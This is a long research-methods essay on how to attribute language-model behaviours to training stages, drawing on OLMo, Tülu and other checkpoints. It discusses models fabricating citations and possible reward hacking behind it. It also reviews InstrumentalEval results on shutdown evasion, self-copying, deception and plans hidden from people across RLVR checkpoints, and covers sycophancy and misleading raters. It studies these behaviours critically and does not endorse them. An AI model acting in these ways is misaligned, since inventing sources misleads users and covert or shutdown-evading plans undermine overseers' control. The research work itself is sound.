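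Asking for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for invented sources. The request for detailed paragraphs tests this. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated sources in 45% of their answers to that request, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for citations. The gap was 28.4 points (95% interval 25.6 to 31.1), so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

These results support the claim that the instruction caused the additional fabrication in these checkpoints, since the weights and questions were identical and Naboulsi chose which instruction to add. The interaction also shows that post-training, as Ai2 carried it out, changed how these models respond to the instruction. But the experiment can't show that a reward produced that change, because nobody varied the reward and three of the nine post-trained checkpoints had only been through SFT.

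Comparing stages and varying the prompt together is still more informative than doing either alone. A stage comparison with one prompt would have missed how strongly fabrication depends on the request, and a prompt experiment on finished models would not have shown that three base models respond differently. The p-value for the interaction, about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, reflects tens of thousands of answers, but a claim about other lineages rests on only three lineages.

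### A fourth base model changes the conclusion

After the null result for the stage prediction, Naboulsi found that the test had used too few of the registered checkpoints. Naboulsi then added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B from the original list, which raised the chance of detecting the registered effect to 83%. These three were chosen by a rule before any of them produced an answer. There was again no extra rise on obscure-but-real questions, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.93.

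The Qwen base model behaved differently from the others in the prompt experiment. These are its observed rates beside theirs.

| Base model | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Asking for citations reduced fabrication in three base models but not in the fourth, Qwen, so Naboulsi withdrew the claim that this holds for base models generally. Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen differs, but instructions in its pretraining data could be the reason.

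The main interaction remained, at 41.5 percentage points. Its odds ratio fell much further, from 101.6 to 6.75. The statistical model estimated a rate of only 0.8% for the original base models when the prompt asked for citations, and when a rate is that close to zero, a small change in percentage points can be a very large change in odds. The difference in percentage points is therefore the more stable summary here.

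### How reliable are the fabrication labels?

To decide whether a citation existed, Naboulsi first searched legal and scholarly databases, then gave the doubtful cases to a language model with web access. In a first check of 50 citations, this procedure matched 96% of the human labels, while calling every citation real would have matched 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the procedure was 72% accurate, while calling every citation real would have been 55% accurate. When the procedure labelled a citation as fabricated, it was right about 78% of the time, and it caught 78% of the fabrications. Naboulsi labelled both samples alone, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

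The harder sample also exposed errors among the citations that the databases had confirmed. Rechecking those citations raised the interaction in the prompt experiment from 33.5 to 47.8 points. The effect is large either way, but its size depends heavily on the measuring procedure.

The judge also drifted, labelling 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of models and questions barely changed. Tests found no sign that the drift affected some training stages more than others (p = 0.83), but one of two tests found that it differed between prompts, mostly when the prompt permitted uncertainty. The absolute rates are less reliable than the large differences between checkpoints and prompts.

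### Would invented citations earn reward?

The reward account requires a training signal that favours citations whether or not they are real. To show that such a signal is plausible, Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of the citations in Tülu 3 answers. It rated the answer from OLMo 2's final model above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, so the scorer was mostly counting citations. Half of its training answers came from post-trained checkpoints, and it may only have learned to recognise such answers. The experiment doesn't show what Ai2's preference data rewarded.

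Evidence on whether people prefer answers with more citations is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on answers from models with web search, found that they do. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers and found that researchers, who had access to the cited sources, preferred fewer citations overall but a wider range of sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points when researchers judged, and by 12.8 points when the reward model Skywork did. A reward model may therefore penalise adding citations, the behaviour it is supposed to have encouraged.

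The stage results also fit poorly with the reward account. Most of the rise occurs at SFT, which uses no reward. Tülu 3's last stage does use one, but it rewards mathematics and following precise instructions, and fabrication hardly changed there. If reward matters, it more likely acted through the preference pairs at DPO, or indirectly through SFT examples written by models that had already learned to cite. Since Ai2 published both datasets, researchers could count the citations in them and check whether the cited works exist before training anything.

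### Instruction-following and the missing experiment

Post-trained models follow requests more readily than base models. A model that complies with a request for two citations but can't look anything up will invent some, even if no reward ever favoured invented sources. The length control doesn't test this explanation, but the rates by question type, averaged over the original twelve checkpoints, fit it fairly well.

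| Question type | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty permitted | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-real | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure-but-real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

Asking for citations had its largest effect on known-real questions. The prompt required at least two, so a model that remembered one real source may have invented another to comply. Permitting uncertainty reduced fabrication on every question type, especially unanswerable questions. A model that follows instructions would fabricate more under the first prompt and less under the second, but a model trained with a reward for citations could do the same, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

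Training with search tools could also teach a habit of citing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) suggests this for newer DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, which cite far more than their predecessors and expose users to more fake references. The models may have learned to cite pages they retrieved, then kept adding citations when they had no search tool. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof requires changing the reward during training. Two small experiments each provide part of such a test. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, but Sahoo and Shenk didn't run a comparison with another reward or check the cited cases against a legal database. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language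 Models*, Goyal rewarded Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for citations that exist and penalised invented ones. The share of citations that were invented fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, while the number of references per answer barely changed. Each experiment used a single seed, and Goyal's test had only 40 questions.

Together, these studies suggest that rewards can change both how often a model cites and how often its sources exist. Their results can't be compared directly because the studies differ in model, subject and prompts as well as reward. Experiments that change the reward can also be flawed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined a study in which training on human feedback appeared to teach models to mislead their raters. In the one setting it tested, the re-examination traced the simulated reward hacking to faults in the experimental setup.

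A direct test would train several copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same questions. One group would get a reward for every citation, another only for citations to sources that exist, and a third would get no reward for citations. If the first group invented more sources than the other two across several seeds, rewarding every citation would be a cause. If all three groups invented sources equally often when the prompt required citations, instruction-following would be the better explanation.

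## Using checkpoints saved within a stage

Before retraining anything, a researcher can examine the existing run more closely, because some developers save copies of the weights during a stage as well as at its end. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* explains how to load them by step number, so anyone can test the model after 200 or 800 steps of RLVR. These intermediate checkpoints show when and how the model changes, and whether the released endpoint is typical of the checkpoints just before it. But they all come from one run, and they don't isolate the cause of a change any better than the endpoints do.

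### Instrumental behaviour during RLVR

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these checkpoints to study instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would take similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. RLVR trains a model to achieve an objective, so they asked whether it makes such behaviour more common.

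They tested OLMo 3 7B Think at 16 checkpoints on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks on evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It has to describe its plans, including any steps that people might not notice. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. A high score means the response contained instrumental reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model has a corresponding goal.

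| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 | 25.0% |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 50 | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 100 | 28 | 36.8% |
| RLVR step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 450 | 27 | 35.5% |
| RLVR step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| RLVR step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
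| Final | 9 | 11.8% |

The three endpoints alone would have shown the rate rising at DPO and falling at RLVR. The intermediate checkpoints also show that it stayed near its DPO level for about 450 RLVR steps before falling.

Alparslan and colleagues instead describe a rate that rises early in RLVR and peaks at step 200. The evidence for that rise comes mostly from the step 200 checkpoint. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the DPO rate. If the true rate had been 38% throughout and every response were an independent draw, the highest of nine checkpoints would reach about 46% on average. The real noise is probably smaller because the same tasks recur, so step 200 may have been an unusual checkpoint. Even so, the rates on either side of it were 34.2% and 38.2%, so a general increase during early RLVR is unlikely.

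The paper also fits a regression with a bend at step 200, the highest point in the data, and reports a significant decline after it. The printed coefficients imply values between 7 and 20, but the mean scores being fitted range from 22 to 42 on the same scale, so at least one coefficient must be wrong.

Shorter series of checkpoints can be misdescribed too. *Trust, but Don't Verify* measured how much more OLMo 3 models trust a source with a coherent description of its methods than one with an incoherent description. The paper describes the improvement over training as monotonic, but the score fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.53 and 0.61 at two points in RLVR.

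### Testing the change between endpoints

Between SFT and the final checkpoint, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started. The other 60 had the same outcome both times. McNemar's test treats the 16 changes as coin tosses, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{16}{k}\frac{1}{2^{16}}=\frac{2\times 697}{65{,}536}\approx 0.021.$$

This is decent evidence that the final checkpoint gives fewer instrumental responses than the SFT checkpoint. The paper's own tests use the continuous scores, and it reports their results inconsistently. The abstract gives p = 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. The tests in the body are one-sided and can detect only a reduction, which is hard to justify when the study's original question was whether RLVR increases the behaviour. Doubling the values to make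 the tests two-sided gives 0.018 and 0.04. All are below 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

However, Ai2 started RLVR from the DPO checkpoint, so the effect of the RLVR stage is the change from DPO, not from SFT. The rate of instrumental responses fell by 26.3 points from DPO, twice the reduction from SFT that the paper emphasises. Alparslan and colleagues published paired counts only against SFT, but the totals put an upper limit on the p-value. There were 29 instrumental responses after DPO and 9 after RLVR. The p-value is highest if no task is in both groups, meaning that 29 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 9 started, and even then it would be about 0.002. The rise at DPO is less certain, because 18 tasks started and 8 stopped (p = 0.08).

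The 0.5 threshold makes the fall look larger than it is in the scores themselves. From SFT to the final checkpoint, the rate fell by more than half, while the mean score fell by about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224.

Alparslan and colleagues also tested the SFT and final checkpoints of the 32B Think model, where the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Between the two checkpoints, 17 tasks stopped counting toward the rate and 7 started (exact two-sided p = 0.06). The direction matches the 7B result, but without the DPO checkpoint, the comparison can't show whether the larger model had the same rise before RLVR.

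### Is the final checkpoint typical?

Developers often decide when to stop a run for practical reasons. Ettinger and colleagues ended the extended RLVR run behind OLMo 3.1 because compute was limited, while the model was still improving. If Ai2 had released the 7B model at step 600, its instrumental rate would have been 31.6%, and a comparison with SFT would have suggested an increase.

The final 7B checkpoint has the lowest rate of the 16, which may partly be luck. The last three checkpoints average 15.8%, still well below the SFT rate. Averaging reduces the noise from any one checkpoint, but if the rate is still falling, the average will be higher than the current rate.

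Scatter between late checkpoints may also indicate which tests would vary most if someone repeated the run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter base models, changing the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks that fluctuated most between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary most between runs, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. These were pretraining runs evaluated on knowledge, mathematics and code, so they don't provide a run-to-run standard deviation for instrumental behaviour after RLVR.

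More checkpoints from the same run can't show how much results vary between runs. The model at step 1,050 includes every update that produced the model at step 800, so the low rates from step 800 onwards are repeated measurements of one decline. In another run, the rate might fall earlier, later or not at all. Chang and colleagues found that changing only the post-training seed can change how often a model refuses.

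### Could the judge or the prompts explain the fall?

To check GPT-4o's labels, Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses. The two judges agreed on 55% of tasks at step 200 and 88% at the final checkpoint. The researchers suggest that the final responses were easier to classify, and they treat the high agreement as support for their conclusion.

The figures have a simpler explanation. If the second judge never labelled a response instrumental, the judges would agree on exactly the responses that GPT-4o had also cleared:

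$$\text{agreement}=1-\text{GPT-4o's rate}.$$

This holds exactly at 10 of the 16 checkpoints, including SFT (75% and 25%) and the final one (88.2% and 11.8%), and is off by at most three tasks at the other six. The average gap between the judges' scores also nearly equals GPT-4o's average score, which suggests that Gemini scored almost every response close to zero. Gemini may have applied a much stricter standard, or the scoring may have failed. Either way, the increase in agreement mostly follows from the fall in GPT-4o's rate, so it does not confirm that fall.

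The whole fall after DPO could be due to the judge, GPT-4o, detecting a smaller share of instrumental responses. Assuming no false positives, that share would have to be less than a third as large at the end as it was before the fall. Only hand-labelling responses from each stage can rule out such a big change.

Prompt framing is a weaker rival explanation, because every checkpoint received the same 76 prompts. Framing could produce a trend only if the checkpoints responded to it differently. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 prompts as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral, and found that framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores. When they repeatedly removed the direction in the scores that best predicted the harmful label, the mean score at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places.

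The unchanged means offer limited reassurance. Removing four directions from real data would normally shift at least some of the means. If the code subtracted the means before removing the directions and added them back afterwards, the check could not have failed. Reporting the decline separately for harmful and neutral prompts would be a simpler test.

The prompts might also measure willingness to follow instructions, since some of them invite indirect methods. But RLVR raised the same model's IFEval score for following instructions by 12 points while the model's instrumental rate fell, which is evidence against this being the main explanation.

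### Did the model finish its answers?

Ai2 recommends allowing OLMo 3 Think 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, but Alparslan and colleagues allowed 1,024. The OLMo 3 reasoning models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens during RLVR training, though mathematics and code probably need longer reasoning than a question about a conference. If the limit cut off many responses, GPT-4o was often judging the start of the reasoning without seeing an answer.

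The 1,024-token limit could create a trend across checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7B Think model's outputs became slightly shorter early in RLVR and then slowly longer. With longer reasoning, the model may still be restating the task when it reaches the limit, so fewer instrumental plans would appear. The late fall in the measured rate could then occur with no change in what the model would finally propose. The limit could also raise the measured rate by cutting responses off after the model had considered a deceptive plan but before it rejected the plan. Alparslan and colleagues don't discuss the limit as a rival explanation, and whether it had either effect is unknown.

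The study's responses were saved, so without running the model again, someone could count how many at each checkpoint contain the marker that closes the reasoning. If nearly all of them do, truncation is not a serious concern. If many don't, the 16 checkpoints should be rerun with the recommended limit, for a total of 1,216 responses, and the judge should score the reasoning and the final answers separately. A similar fall in the final answers' scores would show that truncation was not responsible. If those scores didn't fall, the published trajectory would mainly describe how the model begins its reasoning.

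Even if the fall remains after that check, its cause would still be uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking mathematics or code gives a model little incentive to deceive or acquire resources, and that constraints on drift from a reference model may also matter. But Ai2 removed the penalty for such drift from OLMo 3's RLVR stage. About a fifth of the prompts in that stage were general chat, and a language model judged the answers to them. Those judgments could have discouraged instrumental responses, as could any other effect that accumulated over the run. Researchers have to change the training to separate these explanations, as Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) did in *Value Drifts* when they tracked the values that models express.

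### Representation geometry in Tülu 3.1

Intermediate checkpoints can also show changes inside a model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Tülu 3.1 8B, a later version of Tülu 3, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They recorded the model's internal vector for the last token of many texts and calculated how many directions the vectors effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, this effective rank is

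$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Two directions with equal shares give a rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR.

They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 RLVR steps beat the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256. An intermediate RLVR checkpoint also beat the later one at pass@256. Whether more RLVR helped therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

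An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its average pass@16 is 28% and its average pass@256 is 99%. If RLVR raises the chance to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, both averages become 50%.

Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions, though they call their findings primarily correlational. Both the rank and pass@256 fell during RLVR, but many other quantities also change steadily over a long run. Results from other lineages also complicate the interpretation. SFT and DPO removed most of the diversity in the answers of OLMo 3 and OLMo 2, while the same kinds of stage raised the effective rank in Tülu 3.1. More directions in the internal vectors therefore don't necessarily mean more varied answers.

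Part of the Tülu trajectory also comes from training runs other than the released model's, because Li and colleagues reran Ai2's recipe to get the intermediate SFT and DPO checkpoints.

Small changes in a model's geometry should be compared with the differences between repeated training runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured which internal features of Qwen3 1.7B are active together, before and after training. SFT changed this pattern by 0.057 to 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, while SFT runs with different seeds differed from one another by only 0.034 to 0.038. Short runs of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, changed the pattern no more than repeated runs differed. This doesn't refute the fall in effective rank during Tülu 3.1's RLVR stage, which was much longer and was studied with a different measure. But that fall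 was seen in only one run, so we can't tell how much of it would recur.

Chen and colleagues also had to withdraw a trend over training steps. They had counted how many of four DPO runs were further from the base model than any two of the runs were from each other. The count was 0 at 12 steps, 2 at 29 and 4 at 60, which looked like a steadily growing effect. But they had analysed the base model and most of the trained models on different types of GPU. When they repeated the analysis on a single type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3.

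## Deciding when to retrain and how much to control

Researchers need to retrain to support a claim that the dataset, the algorithm or the base model caused a change, but they rarely have to repeat the whole pipeline. They can start with the part whose outcome could prove the claim wrong.

### When "DPO did little" is a fact about the data

Bhatia and colleagues studied which part of post-training determines the opinions a model expresses. They took four base models (Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, Qwen3 at 4B and 8B) and ran SFT with one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported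 the topic, opposed it or was neutral. They define drift as the change between two training stages in the average probability of a stance across a topic's questions.

Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, while training it on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Much of WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5 declining to take a position, which it did in 62% of 500 sampled neutral examples.

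WildChat is also about five times as large as Alpaca, so its runs took roughly 6,000 steps, compared with 1,100 for Alpaca. The extra training can't explain the result, because the neutral stance came close to its peak about 540 steps (9%) into the WildChat run.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further with three preference-training algorithms: PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They first used standard preference data, including UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 answer pairs. Then they built pairs in which the two answers differed widely in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. One version of the dataset labels the supporting answers as preferred, and the other uses the same text with the labels reversed.

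The table shows the change in support for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The wide-gap columns use the version that prefers supporting answers. The paper doesn't name the model behind the standard-data figures, but the surrounding text suggests it is the same one.

| Topic | PPO, standard | PPO, wide gap | DPO, standard | DPO, wide gap | SimPO, standard | SimPO, wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
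| Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.11 | +0.43 |

Suppose a developer had released only the WildChat SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained on UltraFeedback. An outsider would have measured a 0.02 rise in support for immigration and might have concluded that DPO hardly affects opinions. Yet the same algorithm, starting from the same checkpoint, raised support by 0.53 with other pairs. With the labels reversed, it raised opposition by 0.46. (The paper's text gives 0.46 as a rise in support, but its detailed results assign it to opposition.)

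The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly take similar stances, so the contrast between them gives DPO little signal about which opinions to favor. Because a released chain has only one dataset at each stage, comparing its checkpoints can't show whether a small effect comes from the algorithm or the data.

The evidence about the algorithms is weaker. A wider gap consistently increased the drift only for DPO. SimPO moved immigration and climate answers about as far with standard data, and its 0.27 on climate is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "minimal to no" drift. Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ they used for the other two algorithms. They attribute DPO's larger effect to its loss function, but the higher learning rate could be responsible.

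The ranking of PPO and DPO also changes with the starting model. In another of the paper's fine-tuned models, PPO increased opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54 and DPO by 0.31. The paper reports no repeats with other seeds. The comparison of two datasets under DPO is more reliable than the ranking because the settings are the same for both datasets and the differences in results are very large.

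### Crossing base models with datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied whether a model's cognitive biases come from its base model, its SFT data or chance. For example, they tested for anchoring by asking a model what share of a budget to allocate, both with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where positive values match the human bias. They measured 32 biases this way.

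Two released models had shown opposite patterns on some of the biases. One was OLMo 7B, which Ai2 had fine-tuned on its Tülu 2 data, and the other was Google's T5 11B, fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks called Flan. On belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, they scored −0.32 and 0.50 for valid arguments. The 0.82 gap could come from the base models or from the data. Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained all four combinations, with three seeds each, which makes $2\times2\times3=12$ runs. These are the averages for the same bias:

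| Base model | Tülu 2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the base model shifts the score by about 0.3, and changing the data shifts it by 0.03 at most. The two released models differ in both base model and data, so no amount of testing on those two alone could have separated the effects.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and grouped the points by base model or by dataset. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model it is

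$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to models in the same group and $b$ the average distance to models in the other. The mean was 0.104 when they grouped by base model, 0.028 by dataset and 0.014 at random. The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is a weak grouping on a scale that ends at 1. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different ones. When the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, grouping by dataset also did significantly better than chance (0.034, against 0.066 for base model).

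Repeating the training with different seeds was essential for some biases. OLMo with Tülu 2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, so even the sign of a single run's score would have depended on the seed. But the experiment still covers only two base models. Itzhak and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, but OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. The experiment shows that the choice between these two base models matters more than the choice between these two datasets, but it doesn't show which feature of the base models is responsible.

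They checked the result of their retraining experiment on six publicly released models, made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tülu 2 data or on shared ChatGPT conversations. These models again grouped by base model.

### Public pairs beside controlled runs

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses each kind of evidence for a different purpose. Wang and colleagues looked for the internal features that accompany repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). They first compared ten public pairs of base and Instruct models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

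They measured how clearly the repetition features' activity separated repetitive text from ordinary text, and how much steering those features changed the model's behaviour. From base to Instruct, separation rose in four pairs and fell in six, while the effect of steering rose in seven and fell in three. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't simply erase the mechanism behind repetition. Comparing these pairs can't identify which part of the training caused the changes.

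For that question, Wang and colleagues trained 12 models from the Llama 3.1 8B base. They trained towards more or less of each behaviour, using SFT, DPO on the base model, or SFT followed by DPO. They summarised the features for a behaviour as a small set of directions and measured how far training moved them:

$$S=\frac{1}{r}\lVert U_0^\top U_t\rVert_F^2.$$

$U_0$ and $U_t$ each contain $r$ perpendicular unit vectors, from before and after training respectively. A value of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and 0 means the two spaces are perpendicular. The average was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. Wang and colleagues, who used only DPO for reward optimisation, conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry.

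Using public pairs for breadth and controlled runs for attribution is a good design, but these runs don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. SFT had twenty times DPO's learning rate and ran for 100 to 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. SFT therefore got 33 to 200 times as much training, measured as peak learning rate times number of steps.

DPO also barely changed sycophancy. On the first of the study's two behaviour scores, the models trained for more and for less sycophancy differed by 0.44 after SFT and by 0.03 after DPO. With so little change in behaviour, it isn't surprising that the models' internals changed little too. Every run used seed 42, so the study gives no estimate of run-to-run variance.

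Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout these runs, which allows a fairer comparison without more training. They could find the SFT checkpoint where behaviour had changed as much as it did by the end of DPO, and compare its geometry with that of the final DPO checkpoint. If SFT had still moved the directions further, the case for a difference between the algorithms would be much stronger.

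### What developers' own tests can settle

Developers have the original data, code and settings, so they can change one part of a recipe without finding substitutes for the rest. Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's 8B SFT stage four times, each time leaving out one group of data. One of these groups, the "persona" data, consists of synthetic problems that a model wrote from the viewpoint of invented people to teach mathematics, coding and following precise instructions.

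| Data left out | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Persona | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

The released SFT checkpoint gives only the first row. In the other rows, removing the persona data lowers the IFEval score by 19 points, and removing the safety data lowers the safety score by 18. Changes of a point or so are less reliable, partly because the first row is the best of five seeds. For instance, Lambert and colleagues write that removing the persona data lowered GSM8K, but their table shows a rise of 0.6.

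Leaving out a group of data also measures only what it adds to the rest. If two groups teach the same skill, each can look unnecessary while the other is present. This may be why removing the persona data lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points, while removing the mathematics data lowered it by 8.

The same project tested other base models with the full SFT data. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 49.4 on MATH, compared with 31.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of base model matters, but without each base model's score before SFT, the comparison doesn't show how much SFT added to either.

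Outsiders can also use developers' tests to learn which details they can change with little effect on the results. Lambert and colleagues trained DPO models on preferences from five different judge models, and the average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. The choice of algorithm needs more care, because in early trials with DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, only the last improved on the SFT checkpoint overall. Tülu 3 therefore uses the DPO objective with each answer's log-ratio divided by the answer's length in tokens, so repeating this stage with the standard DPO loss would change the algorithm.

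For closed models, only the developer can run such tests. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, describes one that removes every stage after SFT. The team ran SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

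The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful prompts, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Another test measured how often a model cheated when told to speed up a program. The SFT-only and production models behaved much alike in all the tests, which surprised the team.

This result, from much larger models, fits the pattern that Bhatia and colleagues found for opinions. The post rightly limits the claim to Gemini, since the rate of instrumental responses in OLMo 3 7B Think fell by 26 points during RLVR. Even where scores on these tests are similar, reinforcement learning could have changed behaviour that the tests don't cover.

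If SFT produces an unwanted trait, the obvious next experiment is to delete the examples that show it and retrain. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. If the trait persists after filtering, the SFT data could still be the cause, because the remaining examples may teach the trait in a form that the filter misses.

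### What each re-run costs and what it can show

Researchers can gather some evidence about the data's role without training a model. Bhatia and colleagues could have predicted the direction of both SFT results by counting stances in WildChat and Alpaca. If a stage's examples are unrelated to the behaviour or lean the opposite way, the data explanation looks weaker.

Beyond that, the price depends on how many training stages someone must repeat to test a claim. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B SFT model on 32 GPUs for 6 hours (192 GPU-hours) and the 8B DPO model on 8 GPUs for 10 hours (80 GPU-hours). The estimates in the table are based on those figures and a price of two dollars per GPU-hour. This assumes that a stage costs the same with different data, at a different place in the training order, or on a different base model of similar size.

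| Experiment | Training runs | GPU-hours | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat DPO from the released SFT checkpoint | 1 DPO | 80 | $160 | The stage's effect recurs in another run |
| Change the DPO data | 2 DPO, with old and new data | 160 | $320 | The data caused the effect, given this SFT checkpoint |
| Remove SFT | 2 DPO, from the base and from the SFT checkpoint | 160 | $320 | DPO's effect depends on earlier SFT |
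| Swap the order | SFT then DPO, and DPO then SFT | 544 | $1,088 | The final behaviour depends on the order |
| Cross two base models with two SFT datasets | 4 SFT | 768 | $1,536 | One factor matters more than the other |
| The same cross with three seeds | 12 SFT | 2,304 | $4,608 | The difference exceeds run-to-run variance |

The experiments that change the data, remove SFT or swap the order of the stages also retrain the original condition. The released checkpoint is a poor control for a new run because its developer may have picked it from several candidates or trained it with different code. Removing the last stage requires no training because the checkpoint from the previous stage is already public.

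Repeating any of these experiments with more random seeds can multiply the compute it needs. If the expected effect is small, the extra seeds are worth running before trying a more elaborate design.

In the two-by-two design, three seeds per cell give unequal precision for different claims. If $\sigma$ is the run-to-run standard deviation and the same in every cell, the average effect of the data compares six runs with six and has a standard error of

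$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac16+\tfrac16}\approx0.58\,\sigma.$$

The interaction is the difference between the data's effect on one base model and its effect on the other. Its standard error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac43}\approx1.15\,\sigma,$$

which is twice as large. Twelve runs may therefore detect that the data matter but fail to detect that they matter more for one base model. Halving the standard error of the interaction would take 48 runs.

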